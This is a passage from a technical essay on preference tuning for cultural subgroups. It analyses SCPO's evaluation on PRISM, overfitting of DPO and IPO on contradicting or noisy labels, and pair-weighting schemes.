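Oh and colleagues split PRISM by person, assigning 85% of participants in each of their seven countries to training and 15% to testing. They describe no validation set, a separate group of people whose pairs are used only to choose settings such as the learning rate, the filter threshold τ and the weighting temperature *T*. They call τ = 0.7 and *T* = 1.1 the tuned settings, and these values gave the highest average accuracy on the test participants when they varied each setting. Choosing settings this way tends to make the final test score too high.

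*A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) handles this step better. Its method infers the intention behind a prompt and rewards responses that fit it. The paper divides REAL-PREF, its dataset of culturally specific preferences, into 5,842 training, 730 validation and 731 test examples, and chooses settings and stopping points by validation score. However, GPT-4 wrote both responses in each pair, one to fit a community's norms and one to violate them, and human reviewers checked the data for accuracy. The dataset therefore has no participants to hold out, and a good test score shows agreement with GPT-4's account of a community, which may differ from what its members would choose.

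Splitting a small subgroup three ways leaves few people in each part. PRISM's 47 Israelis would divide into about 33 for training, seven for validation and seven for testing. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country preference dataset, describes PRISM as too small to train country-specific adaptors (small sets of extra weights added to a shared model).

Cross-validation by person measures accuracy on all 47 people instead of seven. The developer divides them into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. In each round, the developer must choose the settings using only the four training groups, for example by setting one of them aside. This requires training at least five models, which is practical for a small reward model.

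### Accuracy on agreeing and contradicting pairs

With the test people fixed, the developer should report both the full subgroup test and the contradicting test. Let *d* be the share of contradicting pairs in the test set, which is the contradiction rate *c* of the previous section measured on held-out data. Then

$$\text{full accuracy} = (1-d)\times\text{accuracy on agreeing pairs} + d\times\text{accuracy on contradicting pairs}.$$

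The majority model scores 100% on agreeing pairs and 0% on contradicting ones by construction, so its full accuracy is 1 − *d*. A model that always reverses the majority model scores 0% on agreeing pairs and 100% on contradicting ones, so its full accuracy is *d*.

Readers can therefore calculate accuracy on agreeing pairs when a paper reports both test scores and *d*. In Oh and colleagues' results for Chile, *d* is 45.5% with OpenAssistant as the majority model. After ordinary fine-tuning on all the Chilean training pairs, the model scores 60.0% on the full test and 25.6% on the contradicting test. Its accuracy on agreeing pairs must be (60.0 − 0.455 × 25.6) / 0.545, or about 89%. Fine-tuning thus corrected about a quarter of the contradicting pairs but introduced errors on about a ninth of the agreeing ones.

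Adding the two partial accuracies together shows how well a model identifies the pairs the subgroup disagrees on. Suppose a model reverses the majority model's choice on a random 30% of pairs. It gets 30% of the contradicting pairs right and 70% of the agreeing ones, which add up to 100%. The total is the same for any other percentage, so a total of 100% is no better than chance. The fine-tuned Chilean model's total is about 114%, so it has learned a little about where the labels depart from the majority model. The average for ordinary fine-tuning across the seven countries is about the same.

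A model can get a total above 100% without learning anything specific to Chile, by fixing mistakes that people in any country would object to. The majority model makes some of these mistakes, such as preferring the response that only repeated a question about learning Japanese. Training a comparison model on the same number of US and UK pairs and testing it on the Chileans would show how much of the 14 points comes from general improvement.

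### The best attainable scores

Suppose a model knows every annotator's real preference in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with *a* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.25. It matches the 600 correct labels among the 650 agreeing pairs, or 92%, and the 150 correct labels among the 350 contradicting pairs, or 43%. Overall it matches 750 labels out of 1,000. In general the ceilings are

$$\text{full: } 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{agreeing: } \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)}{1-d}, \qquad \text{contradicting: } \frac{(1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}{d}.$$

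The last of these is one minus the error share among contradicting pairs.

A model can score higher than 43% on the contradicting test, but only by disagreeing with the majority more often than the subgroup really does. Suppose it gets all 200 real disagreements right but also reverses the majority on a quarter of the 800 pairs where the subgroup agrees. If flips are random, about 50 of those 200 reversals match a wrong label, which raises the contradicting score to 57%. The other 150 or so turn correct answers into wrong ones.

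| Model | Real preferences matched | Full test | Agreeing pairs | Contradicting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | 80% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Knows every real preference | 100% | 75% | 92% | 43% |
| Also reverses a quarter of real agreements | 80% | 65% | 69% | 57% |
| Always reverses the majority model | 20% | 35% | 0% | 100% |

Only the full test puts these models in the right order. If a model matches a fraction *t* of real preferences, its expected full score is *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*t*, which rises with *t* as long as annotators do better than chance. Random errors shrink the differences between models (here by half) without changing their order. On the contradicting test, a model can keep gaining long after it has started to overfit. A contradicting score is best read as too low or too high compared with its ceiling.

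Oh and colleagues warn that a high score on contradicting pairs may indicate a biased model, especially if the full score is low. But they don't give a figure for how high is too high, which depends on the error rate.

Computing the ceilings requires *d*, *a* and *ε*. The test set gives *d*. The flip rate *ε* has to come from outside the test set, ideally from repeated labels, and *a* then follows from the other two. The small study with ten crowdworkers put the flip rate between 0.12 and 0.31. With SCPO's contradiction rate of 41%, the ceiling is then between 69% and 88% on the full test and between 44% and 82% on the contradicting test. A score of 60% on the contradicting test could therefore be well below the ceiling or well above it.

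Even these ceilings are too high for a subgroup model, because they apply to a model that knows each individual's preferences. If 60% of South Africans prefer a direct figure and 40% prefer a hedge, a model that gives them all the same answer can be right at most 60% of the time, by giving the direct figure. At a flip rate of 0.2, it would match only 56% of the labels. Estimating this lower ceiling requires many members of the subgroup to label the same pair. The share of labels that favour the more popular response is roughly the highest score that any single answer for the group can get, and it already includes the effect of labelling errors.

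The ceilings also assume that errors are random. If annotators often skim long responses and pick the shorter one by mistake, a model can learn to favour short responses and will match the same mistakes in the test data. Its score can then exceed 1 − *ε* on the full test as well. Splitting by person does not prevent this, because different people make the same mistake.

### Averaging over pairs and averaging over subgroups

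A developer who serves several subgroups has to combine their scores. A micro average weights every pair equally, so subgroups with more pairs have more influence. A macro average is the mean of the subgroups' scores, so every subgroup has equal influence. If a model is right on 70% of 900 pairs from one group and 50% of 100 pairs from another, the micro average is 68% and the macro average is 60%. If the smaller group's accuracy falls to 40%, the micro average drops by one point and the macro average by five.

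In January 2026, Imai and colleagues studied small education groups in PRISM and in the English part of Community Alignment, a larger dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected. In each dataset, these groups tended to have margins below both averages.

Their own method, MixDPO, changes the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO multiplies every difference in log-ratios, written Δ, by the same β. MixDPO treats β as a random quantity whose distribution it learns during training, and averages the resulting probabilities:

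$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

For a pair that the model gets badly wrong, with Δ = −40, a fixed β of 0.1 gives the label a predicted probability of 0.018 and a loss of 4.0. If β is instead 0.05 or 0.15 with equal chance, the average probability is 0.061 and the loss is 2.8. The gradient with respect to Δ is also about half as large. This limits the influence of mistaken labels, but also that of correct labels to which the model gives low probability, because the loss cannot distinguish them.

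On PRISM, MixDPO raised both the micro and the macro average of the margin for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Imai and colleagues take this as evidence that MixDPO preserves subgroup preferences better, but the margin is a weak measure of this. Doubling every difference in log-probability would double a positive average margin without ranking any more pairs correctly. Accuracy by subgroup would be more informative, although they evaluated only 425 held-out examples per dataset, which leaves few for the smallest groups.

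They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' responses with those of a model that had no preference tuning. On PRISM, Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of comparisons after DPO and 62.3% after the better version of MixDPO, a gain of 11.2 points. An appendix table for the same model and settings gives 58.7% and 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. Both sets of win rates measure what GPT-4-Turbo prefers, so they can't show whether MixDPO serves people in small education groups better.

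Macro averages can be swayed by results from small test sets, as happens with SCPO. Oh and colleagues average over countries without weighting them by size. The percentages they report when varying the filter threshold are multiples of 1/462 for Chile and 1/122 for Mexico, which suggests test sets of 462 and 122 pairs. Each Mexican pair therefore counts almost four times as much as each Chilean pair. At its default settings, SCPO with both filtering and weighting beats ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 points in the macro average. The gain falls to 0.1 if all pairs count equally, using test sizes inferred in the same way for the other countries. Mexico, where accuracy rises by 6.7 points, accounts for most of the difference.

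Both averages are valid. The macro average is appropriate if each country matters equally, but the least reliable country score has a large influence on it. Publishing each country's result, as Oh and colleagues do, lets readers see where an average comes from. A similar problem arises within a country, because participants with more conversations contribute more pairs. Averaging each person's accuracy first, and then averaging over people, prevents one of Israel's seven participants from dominating its score by having many more conversations than the others.

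### Asking both populations about the same pairs

A more basic problem with the contradicting test is that its pairs depend on which reward model represents the majority. Replacing OpenAssistant with Tülu 3 changes which pairs are in the test, even though the participants' preferences stay the same. Contradicting scores based on different majority models are therefore not comparable, and a developer comparing training methods should use the same majority model for all of them.

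Oh and colleagues concede that their "true country-specific" subset is an operational definition and should not be taken to capture authentic cultural values, since capturing those values would require ethnographic research. The subset's name is hard to reconcile with that concession.

If both populations labeled the same pairs, the test could consist of the pairs where most of the subgroup preferred one response and most of the majority population preferred the other. The labels would also show which of the existing contradicting pairs reflect a preference that the subgroup shares.

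Zhang and colleagues ran a survey with this design on 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts in their own language and chose among four responses, which were the same for everyone who saw that prompt. If the samples were equal in size, each prompt has about 1,000 choices from each country, which is plenty to find where national majorities differ. The survey also found large differences in values within every country, so a national majority's choices may still not represent much of the population.

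The Community Alignment dataset, which came out of the same project, has 233,319 comparisons and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled. Ten labels show whether a prompt divides people but are too few to tell which side is larger. If a population is split 60 to 40, the less popular response will get at least half of ten labels about 37% of the time.

Relabelling PRISM's existing test pairs would also be affordable. Chile appears to have 210 contradicting test pairs. Ten new labels per pair from Chileans and ten from US or UK participants would total 4,200 labels and cost $2,100 at the $0.50 per label that Ghafouri and colleagues used in their example. Ten labels per group would leave many individual pairs uncertain, but the average over all 210 would give a reasonable estimate of how many contradictions reflect a difference between the two populations.

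Collecting more labels can't reveal a preference for responses that annotators were never offered. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion. They then had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's original responses according to chosen values, including traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on these labels beat the untuned originals only about as often as chance. When a model instead generated the four responses together and was told to make them represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models won around 70% to 90% of the time. If a subgroup's distinctive preference is for a kind of response that PRISM's models seldom wrote, neither the full test nor the contradicting test can measure it.

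## How training on contradicting pairs overfits

Training only on contradicting pairs can fail in three ways, even though a developer may expect to gain the most from these pairs because the majority model gets every one wrong. The model may learn to reverse the majority model's choices, it may learn the labelling errors, or its margins may grow so large that the reference policy no longer constrains it. These failures often occur together, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

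### Reversing the majority model

At a threshold of τ = 0.5, SCPO's filter keeps only the contradicting pairs, so every remaining pair has a positive disagreement gap. Oh and colleagues remove the agreeing pairs because they consider them generic examples that the majority model already handles. Removing them also cuts the training data to about half or a third of its original size.

The filter leaves the model with a very easy way to fit what remains. Suppose it multiplies all of the majority model's scores by a negative number, −*k*. On a pair with disagreement gap *g*, the new margin is

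$$-k\,r_{\mathrm{maj}}(x,y_+) + k\,r_{\mathrm{maj}}(x,y_-) = k\,g.$$

Every *g* is positive, so the reversed scores put every training pair in the labelled order, and increasing *k* brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. For the death-penalty pair, which has a gap of 1.08, *k* = 5 gives a margin of 5.4 and a loss of about 0.005. The reversal can also be a simple change to the network, because a reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum in the last layer, and changing the signs of those weights reverses every ranking.

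This solution contains no information about the subgroup. Suppose all the participants had chosen by tossing coins. About half of their labels would contradict the majority model, and the filter would keep only those. A model that reversed the majority model's choices would fit the kept labels perfectly but score 50% on the full test.

SCPO's filter-only models, which Oh and colleagues trained on the filtered pairs without weighting, come close to such a reversal. The table gives averages over the seven countries.

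| Test | Untuned majority model | Trained on all subgroup pairs | Filter only | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, full test | 58.55% | 62.12% | 46.87% | 41.45% |
| OpenAssistant, contradicting test | 0% | 27.37% | 63.01% | 100% |
| Tülu 3, full test | 62.55% | 62.86% | 39.11% | 37.45% |

Oh and colleagues write that filtering leads to "slightly worse model performance" than training on all the pairs, but their table shows a loss of 15 points with OpenAssistant and 24 points with Tülu 3. Both filter-only averages are worse than chance. They suggest that filtering may destabilize training. Unstable training would normally make results vary between runs, but the three runs for each country mostly agree, even though each shuffled the data differently. With OpenAssistant, the reported spread is under two points everywhere except Mexico, where it is 6.6. With Tülu 3, it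 is never more than one point.

In South Africa, the OpenAssistant filter-only model scores 39.6% on the full test and 61.7% on the contradicting test. By the identity that splits full accuracy into agreeing and contradicting pairs, it gets only about 27% of the agreeing pairs right, compared with about 82% for the model trained on all the South African pairs. Across the seven countries, the filter-only models reverse the majority model on 63% of the pairs where the participants disagreed with it and on 64% of the pairs where they agreed. Their accuracies on the two kinds of pair add up to about 99%, compared with 114% for ordinary fine-tuning and 100% for a model that reverses pairs at random. So on average, filtering removed the little that fine-tuning had learned about where the subgroup differs from the majority.

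The results vary considerably by country. The Israeli model reverses 74% of the contradicting pairs and 80% of the agreeing ones, which is close to a general reversal. The Chilean model reverses 58% and 54%, so its choices are barely related to the majority model's.

Tülu 3 appears to reverse almost every pair. Oh and colleagues don't tabulate its accuracy on contradicting pairs, but if it also reverses agreeing and contradicting pairs equally often, its average accuracy of 39.11% on the full test means it reverses about 93% of all pairs. For Chile, its accuracy on the full test is 36.65%, close to the 36.36% that complete reversal would give. Oh and colleagues think the larger model may overfit when it has fewer pairs to train on. A larger network may also be better at finding a single rule that fits every pair.

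For some of the pairs that the filter discards, reversing the majority's preference would mean choosing the worse response. An Israeli participant asked how to mow a lawn. One response listed the equipment and the steps, and the other began "with a push mower, i dont have a lot of money to spend", as though the chatbot were continuing the participant's message. The participant scored them 100 and 12, and the OpenAssistant model ranked them the same way, with scores of 5.79 and −1.93. A model that has learned to reverse the majority prefers the second response, and the filtered training data contains nothing to correct it.

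The filter threshold for these models is unclear. An appendix gives τ = 0.5 as the untuned setting, but a later table lists the filter-only models as trained on 58.45% of the pairs, which is the share that τ = 0.7 keeps. If the threshold was 0.7, about 30% of the training pairs agreed with the majority model. These agreements would all be mild, with score differences below 0.85, while the contradictions could be any size. Reversing the majority model's preferences would still fit most of the pairs, so the explanation holds, but these agreeing pairs would not have been enough to prevent overfitting.

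Contradicting accuracy rose from 27% to 63% on pairs from participants who contributed nothing to training, so the gain doesn't depend on memorizing particular pairs. The model learned the rule that selected its training data, and that rule carries over to any test set selected in the same way. A developer who looked only at the contradicting test would mistake this for a large improvement. Adding SCPO's pair weights to the filtering reverses most of the drop in full accuracy, bringing it back to 62.72%.

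### Labelling errors with nothing to outvote them

In an unfiltered dataset, correct labels on similar pairs can outnumber the errors. Suppose 100 training pairs resemble the lawn-mowing one, both the subgroup and the majority prefer the real answer in all of them, and 10% of the labels are flipped by mistake. With 90 labels for the real answer and 10 against, the model learns to prefer it. The filter removes the 90 correct labels because they agree with the majority model, and leaves the 10 errors, which all favor the wrong answer. More careful annotators would make fewer errors, but any labels the filter kept from pairs like these would still be wrong.

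On pairs where the subgroup really disagrees with the majority, the filter removes the flipped labels and keeps the correct ones. The remaining labels all contradict the majority model, as they do on pairs where every label is an error, so the two kinds of pairs can't be told apart by their labels.

How much this matters depends on the error share. In the earlier example, where the error share is 57%, most of the labels are the opposite of what the annotators wanted. Training on them would push a model that already predicted every real preference correctly toward the wrong prediction on most of the pairs.

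*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses how much label noise preference tuning can withstand, using two models of noise. In the mislabelling model, each label flips independently with probability *ε*. In the uncertainty model, the better response is labelled as preferred with probability σ(difference in true reward / *ω*), so pairs with similar rewards have noisier labels, and a larger *ω* makes all pairs noisier. For a reward difference of 1, raising *ω* from 1 to 2 lowers this probability from 73% to 62%.

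Their theory covers a simplified task in which every prompt has the same two possible answers. It treats the language model's internal representation of each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Half of the *N* training prompts come from a cluster where one answer is right, and half from a cluster where the other is right. The task is easier when the clusters are tight (a larger concentration *γ*) and lie in very different directions. The analysis covers only the early part of training, before the loss has moved far from its starting value.

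Early training is tractable because every DPO margin starts at zero, which gives all pairs equal weight in the first update. That update points along the difference between the average representations of prompts labelled one way and prompts labelled the other. Random label flips scale this difference by 1 − 2*ε* without changing its direction. Sampling noise is roughly √(ln *N* / *N*), and the model learns the right direction as long as the scaled difference exceeds this noise.

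The theorem makes this precise. With high probability, the share of new prompts that the model gets wrong is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{provided that}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}\right),$$

where *d* is the dimension of the representation, 4,096 in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, and *c* is a constant. The noise rate does not appear in the bound on the left. Up to a threshold just below one half, noisy labels do almost no harm if the clusters are tight and well separated. For poorly separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(*γ*²(1 − 2*ε*)²), apart from logarithmic factors. By this formula, going from a flip rate of 0.25 to one of 0.4 takes about six times as many pairs, and halving the concentration takes four times as many.

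The theorem gives no usable guarantee for a small subgroup. Its full statement requires the cosine of half the angle between the clusters to be below 1/5, and the tangent of that half-angle to be at most √(ln *N*). A cosine below 1/5 means a tangent above 4.9, so ln *N* must exceed 24, and the dataset must have more than 26 billion pairs. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter, and the same pattern appears in experiments on much smaller datasets.

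In one set of experiments, Im and Li used artificial clusters in 512 dimensions and training sets of 200, 600 and 2,000 points. As they raised the flip rate, accuracy fell slowly at first, then faster as the rate approached one half. With larger training sets or tighter clusters, the drop came at a higher flip rate.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on collections of statements that Anthropic wrote to test models for particular traits, using 90% of each collection for training and the rest for testing. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, in steps of five points, and averaged ten runs. On "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average representations of the positive and negative statements were 18.3 units apart, accuracy held until a large share of the labels were flipped. On "desire to remove safety precautions", where the distance was 5.1, accuracy began to fall at a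 much lower flip rate. Models that separated the statements more were also more robust, with Llama-3.2-3B the least robust and the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model the most.

These results suggest that training on ordinary subgroup data can tolerate even a flip rate of 0.25, given enough well-separated pairs. Contradicting pairs are less favourable because filtering for them leaves fewer pairs and raises the share of errors. If the subgroup's distinctive preferences are subtle, the pairs are probably poorly separated too. The responses in Im and Li's experiments were also only a few tokens long, and a preference between such short responses is easier to represent than one between two paragraphs.

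Filtering also violates the assumption that makes averaging work. Im and Li assume that flips are independent of everything else, but after filtering at τ = 0.5, every error contradicts the majority model. Even if the errors were independent, an error share of 57% would make the factor 1 − 2*ε* negative (−0.14), and the first update would point in the wrong direction. Their experiments stop at an error share of 50%. Above that, the task mirrors the one below 50%, so more data would make the model more consistently wrong.

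SCPO also starts from the majority model, so it never passes through a phase in which every pair pulls equally.

Mislabelled pairs gain influence as training continues, even without a filter. Suppose a DPO model has learned the real preferences in a dataset with a flip rate of 0.25, with a margin of 3 in the right direction on every pair. The pull from a correctly labelled pair has fallen to about 0.05, while the pull from a mislabelled pair is about 0.95. Mislabelled pairs are a quarter of the dataset but account for about 87% of the total pull. With enough capacity and enough steps, the model will start to memorize them.

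SCPO's training probably ran long enough for this to be possible. Oh and colleagues report up to 1,024 steps with a batch size of eight, or up to 8,192 pairs counting repeats. If Chile's training set is in proportion to its test set, it has about 2,600 pairs, of which about 1,070 would remain after filtering at τ = 0.5. Over 1,024 steps, the model would train on each of those about eight times and, by the same estimate, on each of Mexico's remaining pairs almost thirty times.

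### Why DPO margins keep growing

Even correct labels can cause overfitting if each pair has only one. Suppose 60% of South Africans would choose a direct figure over a hedged answer. A developer who asked all of them would fit a probability of 0.6, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With one participant's label, the recorded frequency is either 100% or 0%, and fitting either exactly requires an infinite reward difference.

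The DPO loss passes this on to the policy. The margin is βΔ, where Δ is again the difference in log-ratios. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so each further step pushes Δ up. With a larger β, the policy doesn't have to move as far to reach a given margin (a margin of 5 requires Δ = 50 at β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 at β = 0.5), but there is still no point at which training should stop.

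The KL term in the RLHF objective is supposed to limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite reward. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe this problem as the loss of a regularizer, because DPO removes the separately trained reward model, which tends to smooth out the labels.

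In practice a network shares its weights across pairs, so it can't move each margin independently. If similar pairs have opposite labels, they push the margin in opposite directions, and it settles at a finite value. Contradicting pairs are also vulnerable to overfitting because filtering removes the opposing labels, so a set that was divided 90 to 10 becomes unanimous.

A reward model has no reference policy, but its scores can inflate in the same way. When a developer then trains a language model on the inflated scores, the model's tie to its reference policy is weaker. Multiplying every score by five has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by five.

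### A finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is an early remedy for unlimited margins. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, along with a general objective that rewards a policy according to some function of the probability that people prefer its responses. In RLHF and DPO, that function is the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit as the probability approaches one, whereas IPO uses the probability itself.

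*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward for a response as the average probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the reference policy. This reward always lies between zero and one, so the KL term can balance it even when the labels are unanimous. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

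At β = 0.1, IPO's target for Δ is 5, which the earlier DPO example reaches with log-ratios of +2 and −3. DPO's loss at that point is still 0.47, so training continues to increase Δ. IPO's loss is zero there, and if Δ rises above 5, training lowers it again.

When several people label the same pair and a fraction *p* of them choose A, the best value of Δ, measured in favour of A, is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β for DPO and (2*p* − 1)/(2β) for IPO. At β = 0.1 these are:

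| Share choosing A | Best Δ under DPO | Best Δ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | unlimited | 5 |

A Δ of 5 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 150 relative to the reference policy. That is a large change to base on one label, but the policy can still produce B.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' original evidence that IPO outperforms DPO was limited to what they call "some illustrative examples". According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the experiment was a synthetic bandit problem, meaning a choice among a small fixed set of options with no language involved.

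### Is a finite target enough?

IPO limits how strongly the model believes a label, but it does nothing to check whether the label is right. Ramesh and colleagues show this indirectly. In a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, minimizing the IPO loss is ordinary linear regression, and its solution is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

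where each row of *X* holds the difference in features between a chosen and a rejected response. Changing β makes the solution longer or shorter but never changes its direction. A developer can therefore shrink every Δ by raising β, and the model will still favour the same response in every pair, including the mislabelled ones.

The squared loss can even increase the influence of errors. If a model justifiably favours the rejected response, with Δ = −20, IPO's pull on that pair is five times as strong as at Δ = 0, whereas DPO's pull never exceeds twice its strength at Δ = 0. When Im and Li flipped more labels, IPO lost accuracy in much the same way as DPO. So did SLiC, a loss that stops pushing once a margin reaches 1. IPO doesn't prevent reversal either, since reversing the majority model still puts every filtered pair in the labelled order.

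A further weakness is that all pairs have the same target. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that this exaggerates slight preferences and dampens clear ones. The Chilean participant's one-point preference about cheating and the South African's 55-point preference in the death-penalty pair would both pull the model towards Δ = 5. Rho instead trains a reward model first and uses its margins to strengthen or weaken the DPO loss on each pair. In a summarization task with a seven-billion-parameter model, this method beat IPO and DPO and led the strongest competitor by about five points in net win rate. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it studies pooled preferences. A small estimated margin is more likely to reflect a real but slight difference there than among a subgroup's noisy labels.

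IPO also only weakly constrains the policy to stay close to the reference policy. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that both DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If the policy multiplies both probabilities by the same number, neither loss changes. In the example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give Δ = 5, but so do −10 and −15. With the second pair, the subgroup's chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference policy, yet the IPO loss is still zero. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody rated. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that trains directly on text from the reference policy's own training data, which keeps the probabilities of individual responses from drifting.

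Calandriello and colleagues argue that fixed data makes it hard to notice when a policy chooses responses unlike any in the dataset. They propose an online version of IPO in which the current policy generates new responses and a preference model labels them. For a small subgroup this is circular, because the preference model would have to learn from the same few contradicting pairs.

Where the responses come from also affects how extreme an IPO policy becomes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling more of the better responses widens the gap between the good ones, provided the preferences have a consistent ranking and some further structure. Comparisons with a very poor response reveal little about which of two good responses is better, since both beat it almost every time. When there are fewer such comparisons, the differences among the good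 responses count for more. PRISM's later turns are sampled in this way, because their responses come only from the model that the participant had rated highest. Nobody has measured whether the effect is large there.

Chen and colleagues also study repeated tuning, in which each round's policy supplies responses for the next round and may replace the reference policy. With aggressive updates, both IPO and DPO can make the policy collapse onto a few responses or, if the preferences are cyclic, keep oscillating between them. A finite target limits how far the policy moves from the current reference policy, so repeatedly replacing the reference policy removes the limit on total movement.

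### What each failure looks like during training

A developer can tell these failures apart by regularly recording training accuracy, accuracy on held-out agreeing and contradicting pairs, held-out loss, and the average margin. The table shows how the mechanisms above should affect these measurements when training starts from the majority model.

| Curve | Reversing the majority | Learning errors | Growing margins |
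|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Rises quickly towards 100% on the filtered pairs | Rises quickly at first, then slowly as the model memorizes errors | Already high and nearly flat |
| Full test | Falls from the start | Rises, peaks and then falls | Roughly flat |
| Agreeing pairs | Falls about as fast as the contradicting score rises | Drifts down after the peak | Roughly flat |
| Contradicting test | Rises, and stays high | May keep rising towards 50% | Roughly flat |
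| Held-out loss on all pairs | Rises | Falls, then rises | Rises although accuracy doesn't change |

Reversal is the easiest problem to miss with the wrong validation set. If the developer filters the validation pairs like the training pairs, the held-out loss will fall along with the training loss, and every curve will look normal. Unfiltered validation pairs reveal the problem within the first few checkpoints. During reversal, the accuracies on agreeing and contradicting pairs will also keep adding up to about 100%.

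Memorized errors disturb the model's choices on new pairs more or less at random, which moves accuracy on every test towards 50%. A model that gets 27% of contradicting pairs right can therefore score higher on the contradicting test while getting worse. Training accuracy is a better warning sign, because accuracy well above 1 − *ε* on an unfiltered training set means that the model is fitting errors. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate *ε* can reverse a small random sample of the training labels and watch when the model starts to match them.

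Growing margins affect held-out loss before they affect accuracy. If a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin has size 2, the average loss is 0.63. If training enlarges every margin to 5 without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 75% but the loss doubles to 1.26, because the model is now confidently wrong on the other 25%. In DPO and IPO, the developer should also plot the log-probability of the chosen response by itself, since the margin can look normal while both responses become less likely.

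Oh and colleagues tried runs of 128, 256 and 1,024 steps with Tülu 3 but publish only final scores. Full and contradicting accuracy after each run would show whether the model reversed the majority's preferences almost at once or after many passes over the same pairs.

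## Weighting pairs by how strongly they contradict the majority

A filter treats all contradicting pairs alike, and the models that Oh and colleagues trained on filtered pairs alone reversed the majority model on nearly two-thirds of test pairs. SCPO adds weights to prevent this. Pairs with a large disagreement gap count for less, on the theory that they are more likely to be errors or extreme views. For a pair with gap *g*, the weight is

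$$W = \min\left(e^{-g/T},\; 1\right),$$

and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_W = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[W \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)\big].$$

The gap is computed with the fixed majority model, while *r* is the reward model being trained. An agreeing pair has a negative gap, so its weight is 1. At *T* = 1, the death-penalty pair, with a gap of 1.08, has a weight of 0.34. The pair about learning Japanese, with a gap of 6.25, has a weight of 0.002, so it would take more than 500 such pairs to match the weight of one agreeing pair. At *T* = 4, the Japanese pair's weight is 0.21.

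A preference is divergent when the majority model assigns a low probability to the subgroup's choice, as it does for the Japanese pair (0.002). The paper's verbal definition mistakenly says "high" instead of "low", even though it adds that the model then strongly prefers the rejected response. The formula for the weight is correct, but a developer who followed the verbal definition would down-weight the pairs on which the majority model and the subgroup agree most.

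The paper's examples of "emphasized" pairs should also be read with care. In one, a Canadian asked what the chatbot could do about wealth inequality and preferred a response that declined to give an opinion. The majority model also preferred that response, scoring it 0.15 against −1.99 for the other. The pair has full weight because the majority model agreed with the Canadian, although the paper lists it under subtle differences.

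### How the weights change the first update

Without weights, a contradicting pair with gap *g* starts with a pull of σ(*g*), compared with σ(−*g*) for an agreeing pair with a gap of the same size. At *T* = 1 the weight cancels this imbalance exactly, because

$$e^{-g}\,\sigma(g) = \sigma(-g).$$

For the death-penalty pair, the weighted pull is 0.34 × 0.75, or about 0.25, the same as for an agreeing pair with the same gap. Contradicting labels no longer dominate the early updates. In SCPO's training data, agreeing pairs outnumber contradicting ones at every gap size, so weighting without filtering pushes the model, on balance, towards the rankings it already has.

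Oh and colleagues report the share of pairs that survives each filter threshold, which makes it possible to estimate the weights. With OpenAssistant as the majority model and *T* = 1, contradicting pairs make up 41% of the data but only about 21% of the total weight. The effective sample size is about 81 per 100 pairs. A filter at τ = 0.5 leaves 41 of every 100 pairs, with an effective sample size of about 25 after weighting. At τ = 0.7, the mildly agreeing pairs that survive the filter have full weight and account for about half of the total, which works against the model reversing every majority preference.

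At τ = 0.5, where no agreeing pairs remain, weighting also makes a model gain less from reversing the majority's scores. Reversal helps most on pairs with large score gaps, which now have little weight. On near-ties, it produces only a small margin, so the model has more to gain from using other features of the responses.

### Raising the weight with the gap

Oh and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, which they call inverse weighting:

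$$W_{\mathrm{inv}} = \max\left(e^{g},\; 1\right).$$

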